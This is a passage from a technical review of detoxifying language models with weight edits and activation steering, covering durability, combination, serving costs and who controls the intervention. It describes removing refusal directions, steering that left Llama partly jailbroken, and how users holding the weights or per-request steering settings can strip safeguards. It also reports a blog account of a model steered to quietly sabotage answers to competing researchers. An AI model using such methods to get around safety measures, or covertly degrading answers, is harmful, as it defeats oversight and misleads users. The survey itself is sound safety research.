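The obvious explanation for the returning refusals is that fine-tuning reversed the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues compared E, the change that the edit made to the weights, with U, the change that fine-tuning made afterwards:

reversal fraction = −⟨U, E⟩/‖E‖²

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. The fraction is 1 if fine-tuning cancels the edit exactly and 0 if the two changes are unrelated. Across 20 runs, the mean was 0.09% and the highest value was 0.79%, for SOLAR after the refusal edit and supervised fine-tuning.

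The recovery ratio measures how much the matrices write along d again after fine-tuning by comparing the length of dᵀW before and after. It averaged 0.4% and never reached 2%.

The recovery ratio and the reversal fraction can disagree. In the earlier example, orthogonalisation changed the row dᵀW from (2, 3) to (0, 0). If fine-tuning then changed it to (0.2, 0.3), both measures would be 10%. If fine-tuning instead changed it to (0.3, −0.2), the recovery ratio would still be 10%, but the reversal fraction would be 0, because the new row is at right angles to the original.

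Fine-tuning changed the weights along d about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the original. Glass and colleagues attribute the low recovery ratio to this mismatch. As the example shows, the mismatch can't explain the low ratio for a fully orthogonalised matrix, because the ratio includes anything written along d, whatever the pattern. The ratio is low in that case because fine-tuning wrote very little along d.

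The refusals must therefore have returned through another mechanism. Suppose a later block triggers a refusal when a weighted sum of the stream's components reaches 1. In the original model, a harmful request produces a component of 1 along d, which has a weight of 1 in that sum, and a component of 2 along another direction e, which has a weight of 0. The edit removes the component along d, so the sum falls to 0 and the model stops refusing. If fine-tuning then raises the weight of e to 0.5, the sum is 1 again and the model refuses, even though no edited matrix has changed.

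Glass and colleagues did not trace the actual route. They measured the attention output projections and the MLP down-projections, but not the token embedding or the query, key and value matrices. They also did not check whether d still influences refusal in the fine-tuned models. If it doesn't, repeating the same edit would achieve little, and a developer would have to find a new direction.

Inspecting an edited model's weights isn't enough, because the behaviour may return even while dᵀW stays close to zero in every matrix. The model therefore needs a new behavioural test after each round of training. Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering where it is available, because an operator can recompute the vector after fine-tuning, but they didn't test a recomputed vector.

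### Would a detoxification edit last?

Apparently no one has published a test of a detoxification edit after later fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues re-tested DINM with other settings, languages and numbers of edits, but not after further training. If toxicity behaves like refusal, fine-tuning on novels or forum posts that contain a few insults could make the model toxic again, while fine-tuning on data without insults might preserve most of the edit's effect.

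However, even harmless data can change a model's toxicity. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) examined models that community developers had tuned for other purposes, such as a new language, and found shifts in toxicity that were hard to predict. Those models had no detoxification edit. A rise in toxicity after fine-tuning an edited model is therefore proof that the edit has failed only if toxicity rises less in an unedited copy given the same training.

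Research on factual edits is another reason for caution. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned them, mostly on common-sense questions unrelated to those facts. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits made with AlphaEdit or MEMIT, another method for editing many facts at once.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
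|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

Glass and colleagues chose full fine-tuning as the worst case for an edit because it can change every weight. In the table, it did the most damage to both sets of Llama 2 edits, but LoRA did more damage to the MEMIT edits in GPT-J and GPT2-XL. The result also depended on the editing method. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA, reducing the success rate from 93.13% to 24.74%, compared with 54.52% after LoRA. Cheng and colleagues found that edits decayed even more when they trained only the unedited layers than when they trained all layers. This fits the idea that training can override an edit's effect without reversing the weight change. But a factual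 edit has to produce one specific answer, so it may be more fragile than an edit that lowers the probability of many toxic words.

### Quantisation after the edit

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, can also undo a change to those weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on models trained to forget particular texts (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, 2024). When the training method also tried to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. They attribute this to the methods changing each weight so little that the old and new values round to the same number.

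Whether that would happen to a detoxification edit depends on its size. Suppose an edit lowers 100 weights by 0.01 each and quantisation rounds to multiples of 0.1. About ten of them will cross a rounding boundary and fall by 0.1, so the total change is still close to 1. If the edit lowers each weight by only 0.0001, most likely none will cross, and the edit disappears. Orthogonalisation makes larger changes than careful unlearning usually does, so it may survive quantisation better.

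Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, found that quantisation weakened factual edits in Llama 3 8B, most steeply between 4 and 2 bits. Whether it was better to edit or quantise first depended on the quantisation method. They did not test detoxification.

The closest evidence on toxicity comes from run-time steering. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, steered Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B after quantising them to 8 bits and to 4 bits. One method added a difference in means at every token, and the other grouped activations into clusters and gave each token its own mixture of shifts. At high strength, the clustered method cut toxicity by 88% to 92% compared with the unsteered model at the same precision. For both methods, vectors computed before 4-bit quantisation worked about as well as vectors computed afterwards, with no significant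 difference in toxicity, though the test could have missed a small one.

The result for the difference in means should carry over to a permanent edit, since adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a bias. This assumes that quantisation leaves the bias at its original precision. This reasoning doesn't extend to ProFS or other edits stored in the quantised matrices themselves.

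Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, also found that quantisation changes steering directions only slightly. They recomputed vectors for sentiment and answer length in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the new and original vectors was at least 0.989 at 8 bits and 0.945 at 4 bits.

However, quantisation can raise toxicity by itself. In Makarov's experiments, 4-bit quantisation made unsteered Granite 12% more toxic. The rise on Gemma was 8%, but not significant after correction for multiple tests. A developer who finds that an edited model is more toxic after quantisation therefore has to quantise the unedited model too, to see whether quantisation weakened the edit or raised toxicity independently of it.

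## Can detoxification be combined with other behavioural changes?

Detoxification and another change, such as one that makes answers more truthful, combine well if each has about the same effect as it does alone and no third behaviour gets worse. Testing this requires comparing four versions of the model: the original, one with only detoxification, one with only the other change, and one with both. Comparing only the original and the version with both could miss, for example, that the second change cancelled half of the detoxification.

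### Adding constant vectors

At a single layer, it doesn't matter in which order the software adds constant vectors:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

The same is true after folding, because both vectors become part of one bias. But their effects can interfere if the directions overlap. Suppose r = (−2, 0) moves activations away from toxicity, as in the earlier toy example, and t = (1, 1) makes answers more truthful. Together they add (−1, 1), so the truthfulness vector cancels half of the detoxification. Removing the part of t that lies along r leaves (0, 1), which no longer affects the toxic coordinate. However, if truthfulness also depends on that coordinate, the shortened vector won't improve truthfulness as much.

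Perpendicular vectors can interfere too, because later layers respond non-linearly. For example, a neuron might output max(0, x + y − 1.5), with x and y both starting at 0. Adding 1 to only one input leaves the output at 0, but adding 1 to both raises it to 0.5.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which summing several vectors for abstract safety-related concepts mostly failed because the behaviours interfered. According to *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues (2024) found that applying several vectors simultaneously worked better than applying one combined vector. The two methods are identical when the layer and strengths are the same, so any advantage must come from using different layers or strengths. Steering at several layers can push activations further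 from their normal range.

Adding vectors seems to work better when they are nearly perpendicular, according to research cited in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026). But other research cited there found that the directions for the "Big Five" personality traits depend on one another, so the vectors for real behaviours aren't always nearly perpendicular.

Steering along several toxicity directions at once can cause similar problems. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) detoxifies models using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split an activation into many features. It warns that steering several toxicity features together may degrade the text, so its constant-steering method uses only one feature at a time.

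### Why the order of projections matters

Unlike additions, projections can give different results in different orders. Let h = (1, 1), let d₁ = (1, 0) be the toxicity direction, and let d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction of another unwanted behaviour. Removing d₁ leaves (0, 1). This has a component of 0.8 along d₂, so removing d₂ gives

(0, 1) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.36)

The activation has a component along d₁ again, equal to −0.48. Projecting in the opposite order gives (0, −0.12), which has no component along d₁ but a small one along d₂. Unless the two directions are perpendicular, only the last projection is sure to remove its direction completely.

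The same happens with permanent weight edits. If one developer orthogonalises a model against the toxicity direction d₁ and another later orthogonalises the published weights against d₂, the writing matrices can write along d₁ again. The result of combining a projection with a constant vector also depends on the order. If the vector is added after the projection, it can restore some of the component that the projection removed.

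The remedy is to remove both directions at once. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for any number of directions, written as the rows of a matrix V:

P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)†V

h′ = (I − P)h

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that still works if some of the directions are redundant. It corrects for the overlap between directions, so their order no longer matters. The permanent version makes the same edit as ProFS, but uses this P and changes every writing matrix.

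However, deleting directions for a second behaviour removes more of the activation. In the example, d₁ and d₂ together span the whole plane, so h becomes (0, 0). A real model's activation has thousands of coordinates and loses a much smaller share, but the model also loses anything useful that it stores along the deleted directions. ProFS already deletes ten directions per edited layer in Mistral 7B, and a second behaviour could add ten more.

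*ORBIT* (2026) also builds a joint subspace for several behaviours, but steers by rotating the activation, which preserves its length. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares one trained subspace shared by all behaviours with separate subspaces that a small network weights adaptively, and favours the separate subspaces.

### First-Order Steering: turning weight changes into vectors

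Developers have had more success combining fine-tuned weight changes than steering vectors. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, therefore start from a separate LoRA adapter for each behaviour and convert the adapters into vectors. They first combine the weight changes by task arithmetic, which is a weighted sum:

ΔW(s) = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

Each strength s is 0 when its behaviour is off and 1 when it is fully on. The activation at a chosen layer depends on these strengths, and for small values it is approximately

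h(s) ≈ h(0) + s₁ ∂h/∂s₁ + s₂ ∂h/∂s₂ + …

with the derivatives taken at s = 0. Each derivative is a direction in activation space and works like a steering vector, except that it varies with the text. Averaging it over many texts gives a constant vector for each behaviour.

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 2s₁ + s₂ + 0.5s₁s₂. The first-order approximation keeps 2s₁ + s₂. With both behaviours fully on, it gives 3 instead of 3.5, because it misses the interaction between them. Kunda and colleagues bound this kind of error by

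error ≤ ½ × Σᵢ max‖Hᵢ‖ × ‖s‖²

Here Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of coordinate i with respect to the strengths (its Hessian), and the maximum is over all strengths between 0 and s. In the example, the bound is 0.71 and the actual error is 0.5. Doubling every strength multiplies ‖s‖² by four, which is one reason to expect strong steering to be less accurate.

Averaging over texts adds a second error, whose mean square is at most L²Q²/2. Here L is the largest distance between two activations in the sample, and Q is an upper bound on how fast the derivatives change from one activation to another. Both error bounds apply to the activation at the steered layer, so they don't guarantee anything about the text the model writes.

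HeRD-Merging (Hessian Regularized Differentiable Merging) tries to make these errors smaller. For two behaviours, it changes the weights by

ΔW(s) = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + ηs₁s₂R

The correction R disappears if either behaviour is off. Kunda and colleagues first train R with η = 1 to make the combined model's next-token probabilities match a target built from the separate models. If a token has a probability of 0.1 in the original model, 0.2 with one behaviour and 0.3 with the other, the target is 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6 before rescaling. They then fix R and choose an η between 0 and 1 that balances this match against the size of the correction and estimates of the two errors.

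The approximation described above would omit R, because the derivative of s₁s₂ is zero at s = 0. Kunda and colleagues instead approximate the effect of the whole weight change, which gives R its own steering vector with strength s₁s₂. Three behaviours then need seven vectors: one for each behaviour, one for each pair, and one for all three together.

### How well did the combined vectors work?

Kunda and colleagues tested three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and pompous, archaic language. They trained an adapter for each style on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 E2B, and generated 100 outputs for each of the eight on/off combinations of the styles. A classifier judged whether each requested style was present. The table shows the percentage of outputs with the style, averaged over the three models. All the steering methods acted at one layer, while the merged adapters changed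 weights throughout the model.

| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: first-order, HeRD-Merging | 19.8 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 46.4 |
| Steering: first-order, task arithmetic | 20.2 | 63.5 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| Steering: Linear-AcT | 1.1 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 30.3 |
| Steering: CAA | 2.1 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 27.4 |
| Steering: RepE | 2.6 | 42.9 | 26.9 | 24.1 |
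| Steering: ODESteer | 0.2 | 37.8 | 31.5 | 23.2 |
| Steering: RE-Control | 0.4 | 32.6 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| Weights: HeRD-Merging | 74.8 | 94.4 | 70.6 | 79.9 |
| Weights: DARE with task arithmetic | 73.5 | 93.3 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Weights: task arithmetic | 74.2 | 94.3 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| Weights: DARE-TIES | 70.0 | 94.3 | 69.1 | 77.8 |
| Weights: KnOTS-TIES | 51.2 | 90.5 | 52.2 | 64.6 |
| Weights: TIES | 51.4 | 76.1 | 55.1 | 60.9 |

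TIES discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts between adapters. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest. KnOTS expresses all the adapters in a shared set of directions before merging them.

First-order steering had the highest average of the steering methods, 16 points above Linear-AcT, but most of that lead comes from one model. On Qwen it reached 64.7%, compared with 25.4% for the next-best method, while its lead was only 3.3 points on Mistral and 0.7 on Gemma. Training may explain some of the difference, as it seemed to in Xu and colleagues' experiments, because first-order steering takes its vectors from trained adapters, whereas CAA averages activations.

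Adherence was much higher with the merged weights (79.9%) than with the steering vectors derived from them (46.4%). Steering at every layer narrowed the gap on Qwen, raising adherence to 81.2%, compared with 92.4% for the merged weights. But it raised Gemma's score only from 32.0% to 34.3% and lowered Mistral's from 42.5% to 35.4%. Among the weight methods, HeRD-Merging scored only 1.4 points higher than DARE with task arithmetic, and on Gemma it scored 3.4 points lower than DARE-TIES.

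Kunda and colleagues write that first-order steering controls both individual and combined behaviours more accurately than rival methods. However, each score pools the outputs for a style alone, in pairs and with both other styles, so the results can't show how much was lost by combining them. In HeRD-Merging's formula, the correction is zero when only one style is on, so the method's 3.8-point advantage over task arithmetic in steering should come entirely from the combinations. These make up three quarters of each score, so the advantage on them should be about 5 points.

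The classifier also doesn't measure fluency. ODESteer had the highest bullet-point score on Mistral, 70.8%, but its sample answer about a faulty graphics card was a short, meaningless string of letters and ones. Kunda and colleagues didn't test toxicity. They chose styles that are largely independent in meaning, which should make them easier to combine than toxicity and refusal.

### Side effects on other behaviours

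Even a single intervention can change behaviours that it wasn't meant to affect. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models to reduce bias, hallucination or refusal, the last to test how easily safety training can be removed. They measured side effects using entanglement, the root mean square of the changes on untargeted tests. For example, changes of +3 and −4 points give an entanglement of about 3.5. The table shows averages in percentage points.

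| Behaviour measured | Steering against bias | Steering against hallucination | Steering against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | – | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Hallucination | 2.2 | – | 3.2 |
| Refusal | 0.7 | 0.8 | – |
| Social behaviours, such as sycophancy | 3.7 | 4.2 | 12.9 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Moral judgement | 3.4 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Of 990 individual changes, 515 made a behaviour worse, 343 improved it and 132 were zero. The harmful changes also tended to be larger, and accounted for 84% of the sum of squared changes.

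The bias column is the closest to detoxification, because in half of the bias test models must agree or disagree with toxic statements from ToxiGen. The side effects of steering against bias appear mild, but the steering was also weak, closing less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score. A stronger intervention might cause larger side effects.

Some effects on single models were also much larger than the averages suggest. Steering Llama to contradict its source text less often left it partly jailbroken and far more likely to agree with toxic statements, even when the steering was gated. Two methods that improved Llama's moral judgement also increased its bias. Adding one of these interventions to a detoxified model could therefore undo some of the detoxification. Suppressing refusal severely worsened Llama's answers on ToxiGen but had a negligible effect on Qwen's, so a side effect found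 on one model may not appear on another.

Gating usually helped. In the refusal experiments, gated steering was more effective than a more cautious ungated setting and had similar side effects. But gating performed poorly on bias because the test prompts resembled the harmless prompts used to calibrate the gate, so the gate opened when it shouldn't have.

Siu and colleagues did not test weight edits, but one of their methods, DIM, projects a direction out of the activations at every layer and token. In Llama, this is equivalent to orthogonalising all the matrices that write to the residual stream against that direction, so the permanent edit would have the same side effects.

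Interventions on traits with no obvious link to safety also need safety checks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering traits such as openness changed how often jailbreak attacks succeeded.

### Tests that include toxicity

At least one method steers toxicity together with other behaviours. MAT-Steer, from *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025), learns separate vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, using 500 positive and 500 negative examples per attribute. Training encourages the vectors to be sparse and nearly perpendicular, and a gate sets how strongly each vector affects each token.

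*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) lists MAT-Steer's scores beside those of its own unsteered model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Higher is better on all three tests:

| Model | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT-Steer's unsteered baseline | 51.8 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| With MAT-Steer | 60.3 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Unsteered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |

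MAT-Steer improved all three scores, raising the toxicity score by 9.5 points, so improving one doesn't have to worsen another. But the scores come from question-answering tasks rather than continuations of toxic prompts, and they don't show whether toxicity would have improved more if it had been steered alone. The attempted replication started from 89% on toxicity, which left little room for improvement.

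No comparable test of permanent edits has been found, such as one combining ProFS or Model Surgery with a truthfulness edit. The nearest evidence comes from merging adapters. *LoRI* (2025) combined adapters for language understanding, mathematics, programming and safety, and found that directly merging ordinary LoRA adapters substantially reduced performance, especially in programming and safety. Its own adapters, designed to interfere less with one another, performed nearly as well when merged as separate adapters did. The contrast with Kunda and colleagues' results suggests that merging works better for writing styles than for such different skills.

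Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined factual edits with unlearning, which makes a model forget chosen material. How well the two worked together, and how much their order mattered, depended mostly on the unlearning method. With all but one method, editing facts didn't stop the model from forgetting the chosen material, perhaps because the two changes targeted unrelated knowledge. Toxicity and refusal may be harder to separate, since both involve the model's response to harmful content.

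## Who controls the intervention in closed and open-weight models?

Whoever runs a model controls activation steering, and whoever holds its weights controls permanent weight edits. The provider of a closed-weight model controls both. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use either method, and the original developer no longer controls either method after release.

### Closed-weight models

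Users of a closed-weight model send and receive text. They can look for prompts that bring out toxic language despite the intervention, but they can't remove the intervention. The provider can therefore choose between the two methods on practical grounds.

Steering is more flexible than a weight edit. The provider can set and log a steering strength for each request, and set it to zero for the next request if something goes wrong. To change or withdraw an edit, the provider has to load another checkpoint. With gated steering, the provider can also log how often the gate opens. If it opens on a fifth of the questions sent to a cooking assistant, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

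Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, found that restarting vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, took 28 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds with Qwen3 32B. Requests in progress lost their cached work. Their own system, which builds steering into vLLM, switches an intervention on or off in microseconds. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, warn of "catastrophic disruption" if a provider takes a model down to retrain and redeploy it. But a provider with many servers can replace them one at a time, and users may not notice.

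A new checkpoint needs a new evaluation, and so does a new steering strength, because text can become incoherent between one setting and the next. A provider that lets customers choose any strength from 0 to 1 has to test the whole range. Steering has a clearer advantage when the provider withdraws it, because setting the strength to zero restores the original model, which has already been tested.

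A fine-tuning service gives customers some influence over the weights, and their training may weaken an edit, as it did in the refusal experiments by Glass and colleagues. The provider can keep applying a steering vector after this training, but may have to recompute it for the new weights.

### Steering many users at once

Setting a different strength for each request is easy in a research script and harder on a busy server, which processes tokens from many requests together. The server stacks their activations into a matrix H with one row per token. Steering then becomes

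H′ = H + s rᵀ

where r is the steering vector and s is a column of strengths, one for each token. Suppose a children's service uses a strength of 1, a general assistant 0.5 and a moderator's tool 0. With r = (−2, 0), three tokens that all start at (3, 1) become (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1). A folded bias adds the same vector to every row, so the provider would need three checkpoints and would have to process the three groups of requests separately.

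Steering can also conflict with a method servers use to save time. To produce one token, a graphics processor runs a long sequence of small programs called kernels, and the main processor normally launches each one. A CUDA graph records the sequence once and replays it with the same array sizes and memory addresses. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), CUDA graphs made Qwen 2.5 7B 1.26 times as fast for a single user on an H100 processor, saving about 3 milliseconds per token. A steering hook written as an ordinary Python function can't be part of the recording, so a server that uses one may have to give up this speedup.

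Sun and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer weight edits. They acknowledge that better engineering could reduce the problem, and it largely has. OrigaMI includes the steering kernels in the recording and changes only the numbers they read from a fixed memory location. A kernel uses one bit for each request and intervention to determine which rows to change. Gates can work in the same way. In one example, a kernel tests the activation at layer 12 and stores the result in GPU memory, where the steering kernels at layers 15 to 23 read it.

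Prefix caching remains a problem. When two requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, servers process it once and reuse the result. If one request steers the prompt and the other doesn't, they can't share that result. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that OrigaMI can't yet apply different interventions to requests that share a cached prefix. Steering only the generated tokens would avoid most of this conflict, because the prompt's activations would be the same for both requests.

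Per-request control also creates a security risk. vLLM Hook accepts a different steering strength with each request, and vllm-lens, a vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference, accepts whole vectors, along with the layers and token positions to steer. Unless a provider removes these settings from users' requests before passing them to the server, users could set the strength to zero or steer the model towards toxicity.

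### How much does steering slow the server?

Adding a steering vector takes negligible arithmetic, far less than a prompt does. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a 100-token instruction to behave well would increase the computation per generated token in Llama 2 7B by 0.41%. The measurable delays come from the software around the addition.

In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built steering into vLLM and measured its speed on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used vectors of zeros so that steering wouldn't change the length of the outputs. The table shows tokens per second for short outputs (up to 128 tokens) and long ones (up to 2,048).

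| Steering | One request, short | One request, long | Batch, short | Batch, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 | 58.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors, all layers | 44.4 | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

For batches of short outputs, steering one layer reduced speed by 10.3%, and steering all 28 reduced it by 12.3%. Most of that slowdown comes from enabling steering at all. Xu, Mei and colleagues describe the overhead for single requests as modest too, but using three vectors made short single requests 34% slower. These percentages would probably be lower for a larger model, because the small model tested does less other work per token.

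Blum and colleagues tested nine interventions and monitoring tools on four models with 8 to 123 billion parameters and found an average slowdown of 1.84%. Projecting a single direction out of every layer was the slowest. In a Llama-type model, a developer can avoid that slowdown by folding the projection exactly into the weights. Blum and colleagues write that running six tools together slowed Llama 3.1 8B by 9.7%, but the speeds they give for the same experiment imply a drop of 8.3%, from 7,435 to 6,815 tokens per second.

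Software designed for research is much slower. Steering one layer increased the time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, compared with 1.2% with OrigaMI. OrigaMI's own developers made these comparisons, but they also found that EasySteer matched their system for simple vectors. For more complicated interventions, EasySteer has to leave the recorded graph at each steered point, which reduced throughput by up to 39%.

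Some adaptive methods slow inference however well the server runs them. HyperSteer uses a second network to compute a vector from the prompt. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that this added an overhead of 3.54 times to prompt processing on Gemma 2 2B, but none to each generated token. Sparse autoencoders, which some detoxification methods use to find toxic features, slow generation more. In Blum and colleagues' tests, running them at five layers increased the time between tokens by 13.5% to 42.8%.

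### Storing vectors and checkpoints

A steering vector for Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers and takes up about 8 KB at two bytes per number. A separate vector for each of the model's 32 layers brings the total to about 262 KB. A checkpoint with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB. One vector works at different strengths, but a hundred edited checkpoints would take up 1.6 TB. GPU memory is a tighter limit than disk space. An 80 GB GPU can hold at most four of these checkpoints, because requests in progress also need memory.

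Steering compares less favourably if the provider stores only the changes to the weights. Orthogonalisation makes a rank-one change to each writing matrix, so it has the same form as a very small LoRA adapter. For Llama 3 8B, the vectors d and dᵀW that define these changes take up about 2 MB. Blum and colleagues mention Punica and S-LoRA, two systems that keep one copy of a model in memory and apply a different adapter to each request. A provider could use them to switch orthogonalisation on for one user and off for another. The server would then apply the change at run time, so it would no longer be a permanent weight edit, and the adapter would add some computation.

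Steering can also use a lot of GPU memory. In one of Blum and colleagues' tests, on Llama 3.1 70B, five sparse autoencoder tools took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. Switching the tools off and reclaiming their memory let the server handle about 50 requests at a time instead of 35.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a steering vector with the weights, but it has no effect unless the person running the model loads it. How easy that is depends on the software. According to Ko and colleagues, vLLM can't modify a model's internal states on its own, so users have to install a plug-in such as vLLM Hook and give it a configuration file that specifies the layers, vector and strength.

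llama.cpp, a program often used to run models on personal computers, supports constant steering vectors, which it calls control vectors. Debian's manual page for the server lists options to load one or more of them at start-up and to set their strengths. The separate tool llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* computes new ones, and release b8416 of llama.cpp added support for the models that still lacked it.

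Changing a control vector is less convenient. In llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2024), a user who steers the style of creative writing reported having to restart the server and reload the model after every adjustment. The request was still open in May 2026. The server already let users change the strength of LoRA adapters while it was running. An orthogonalisation stored as a LoRA adapter might therefore be easier to adjust in llama.cpp than a control vector, though the adapter would also have to cover the token embedding.

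Zhu and Khalili stress that a folded edit produces a standard checkpoint, which needs no hooks or custom code, although folding in a constant shift requires a bias term that many models lack. The edit stays in the model file when other people copy it, convert it to another format or build an application on it, whereas a steering vector in a separate file can easily get lost at any of those steps. Gated steering can't become part of a standard checkpoint, so an open-weight developer who wants its benefits has to persuade users to install custom code.

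Many people use open-weight models through someone else's service, which gives them about as much control over the intervention as they would have with a closed model. In an imaginary example from IBM, a company called BankingCo customises an open-weight Granite model to help its employees recommend products, and uses vLLM Hook to correct occasional errors. The employees could not remove that correction, though BankingCo's engineers could.

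### A default or a safeguard?

A detoxification edit folded into a model's weights is a useful default because everyone who downloads the model gets the less toxic version without doing anything, whereas a published steering vector protects only those who choose to use it. Most people who download a model to summarise documents or write code have no reason to want insults from it.

In an open-weight model, neither a weight edit nor a steering vector is much of a safeguard against someone who wants toxic text. They can leave out the vector or fine-tune the edited model on abusive writing. Glass and colleagues note that targeted fine-tuning can easily remove all of an open-weight model's safety filters. Anyone with the weights can also use the methods in the earlier sections to increase toxicity, by computing a toxicity direction and adding it to the activations, even if the developer has orthogonalised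 the writing matrices. If the developer first released an unedited version, people who kept a copy can go back to it.

Training may make some of these attacks harder. Glass and colleagues cite two methods from 2025 that protect refusal against steering attacks. One simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training, and the other spreads the refusal signal over more of the model. Neither protects against fine-tuning by someone who has the weights, and both concern refusal rather than toxic wording.

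Either method can help safeguard a closed-weight model, because an attacker can use only prompts and perhaps a fine-tuning service. The provider can also screen inputs and outputs, which an open-weight developer can't force anyone to do.

### Have providers steered deployed models?

No provider appears to have published an account of using activation steering to detoxify a model in production. The EasySteer library includes toxicity mitigation, but only as an example for developers to build on.

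Providers document using activations for monitoring. Blum and colleagues cite Google's work on probes that detect misuse in the public version of Gemini, and Anthropic's work on a series of classifiers tested on production traffic, with the more compute-intensive ones reserved for suspicious requests. These tools read activations without changing them, but they suggest that large providers can run this kind of code at scale, so technical difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the lack of documented steering. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes interpretability methods as tools for investigating the model's behaviour during an alignment assessment, which is also different from steering.

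The best-known case of a laboratory steering a model is Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one internal feature amplified. Anthropic briefly made it available to the public in May 2024 as a demonstration rather than a safety measure.

Anthropic's *assistant axis* later tested steering as a way to make models safer. Researchers recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models played 275 characters, and found a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from the rest. They then measured the normal range of activations along that direction. Their method, activation capping, changes only activations outside this range, moving them back to its edge. This resembles Steer-to-Target-Projection with the target at the boundary, and the threshold likewise prevents the intervention from being folded exactly into the weights.

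The researchers tested steering on 1,100 jailbreak attempts covering 44 categories of harm. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by about half and preserved scores on capability benchmarks. In simulated conversations, it also prevented Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions and Llama from encouraging self-harm. However, these tests measured harmful responses rather than toxic wording, and all three models were open-weight models in a research setting. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, an interpretability research platform, offer a public demonstration that compares a capped model with an ordinary one, but Anthropic doesn't state there that it uses capping in Claude.

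*Fable 5's Silent Sabotage* (2026), a personal blog post, describes steering in the regular version of a commercial model. It reports that Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that it would use steering vectors to quietly worsen the model's answers to AI researchers building competing models, and that a backlash made the company reverse the policy within 48 hours. A personal blog is weak evidence, but if the account is accurate, steering has already been part of a deployed model's design, though not to reduce toxicity.

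The case also shows how little users of a closed model can check. The text they receive does not show which steering vector the provider added, how strongly it was applied, or how the weights were edited. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the weights from before and after an edit can subtract one set from the other to see which matrices changed.
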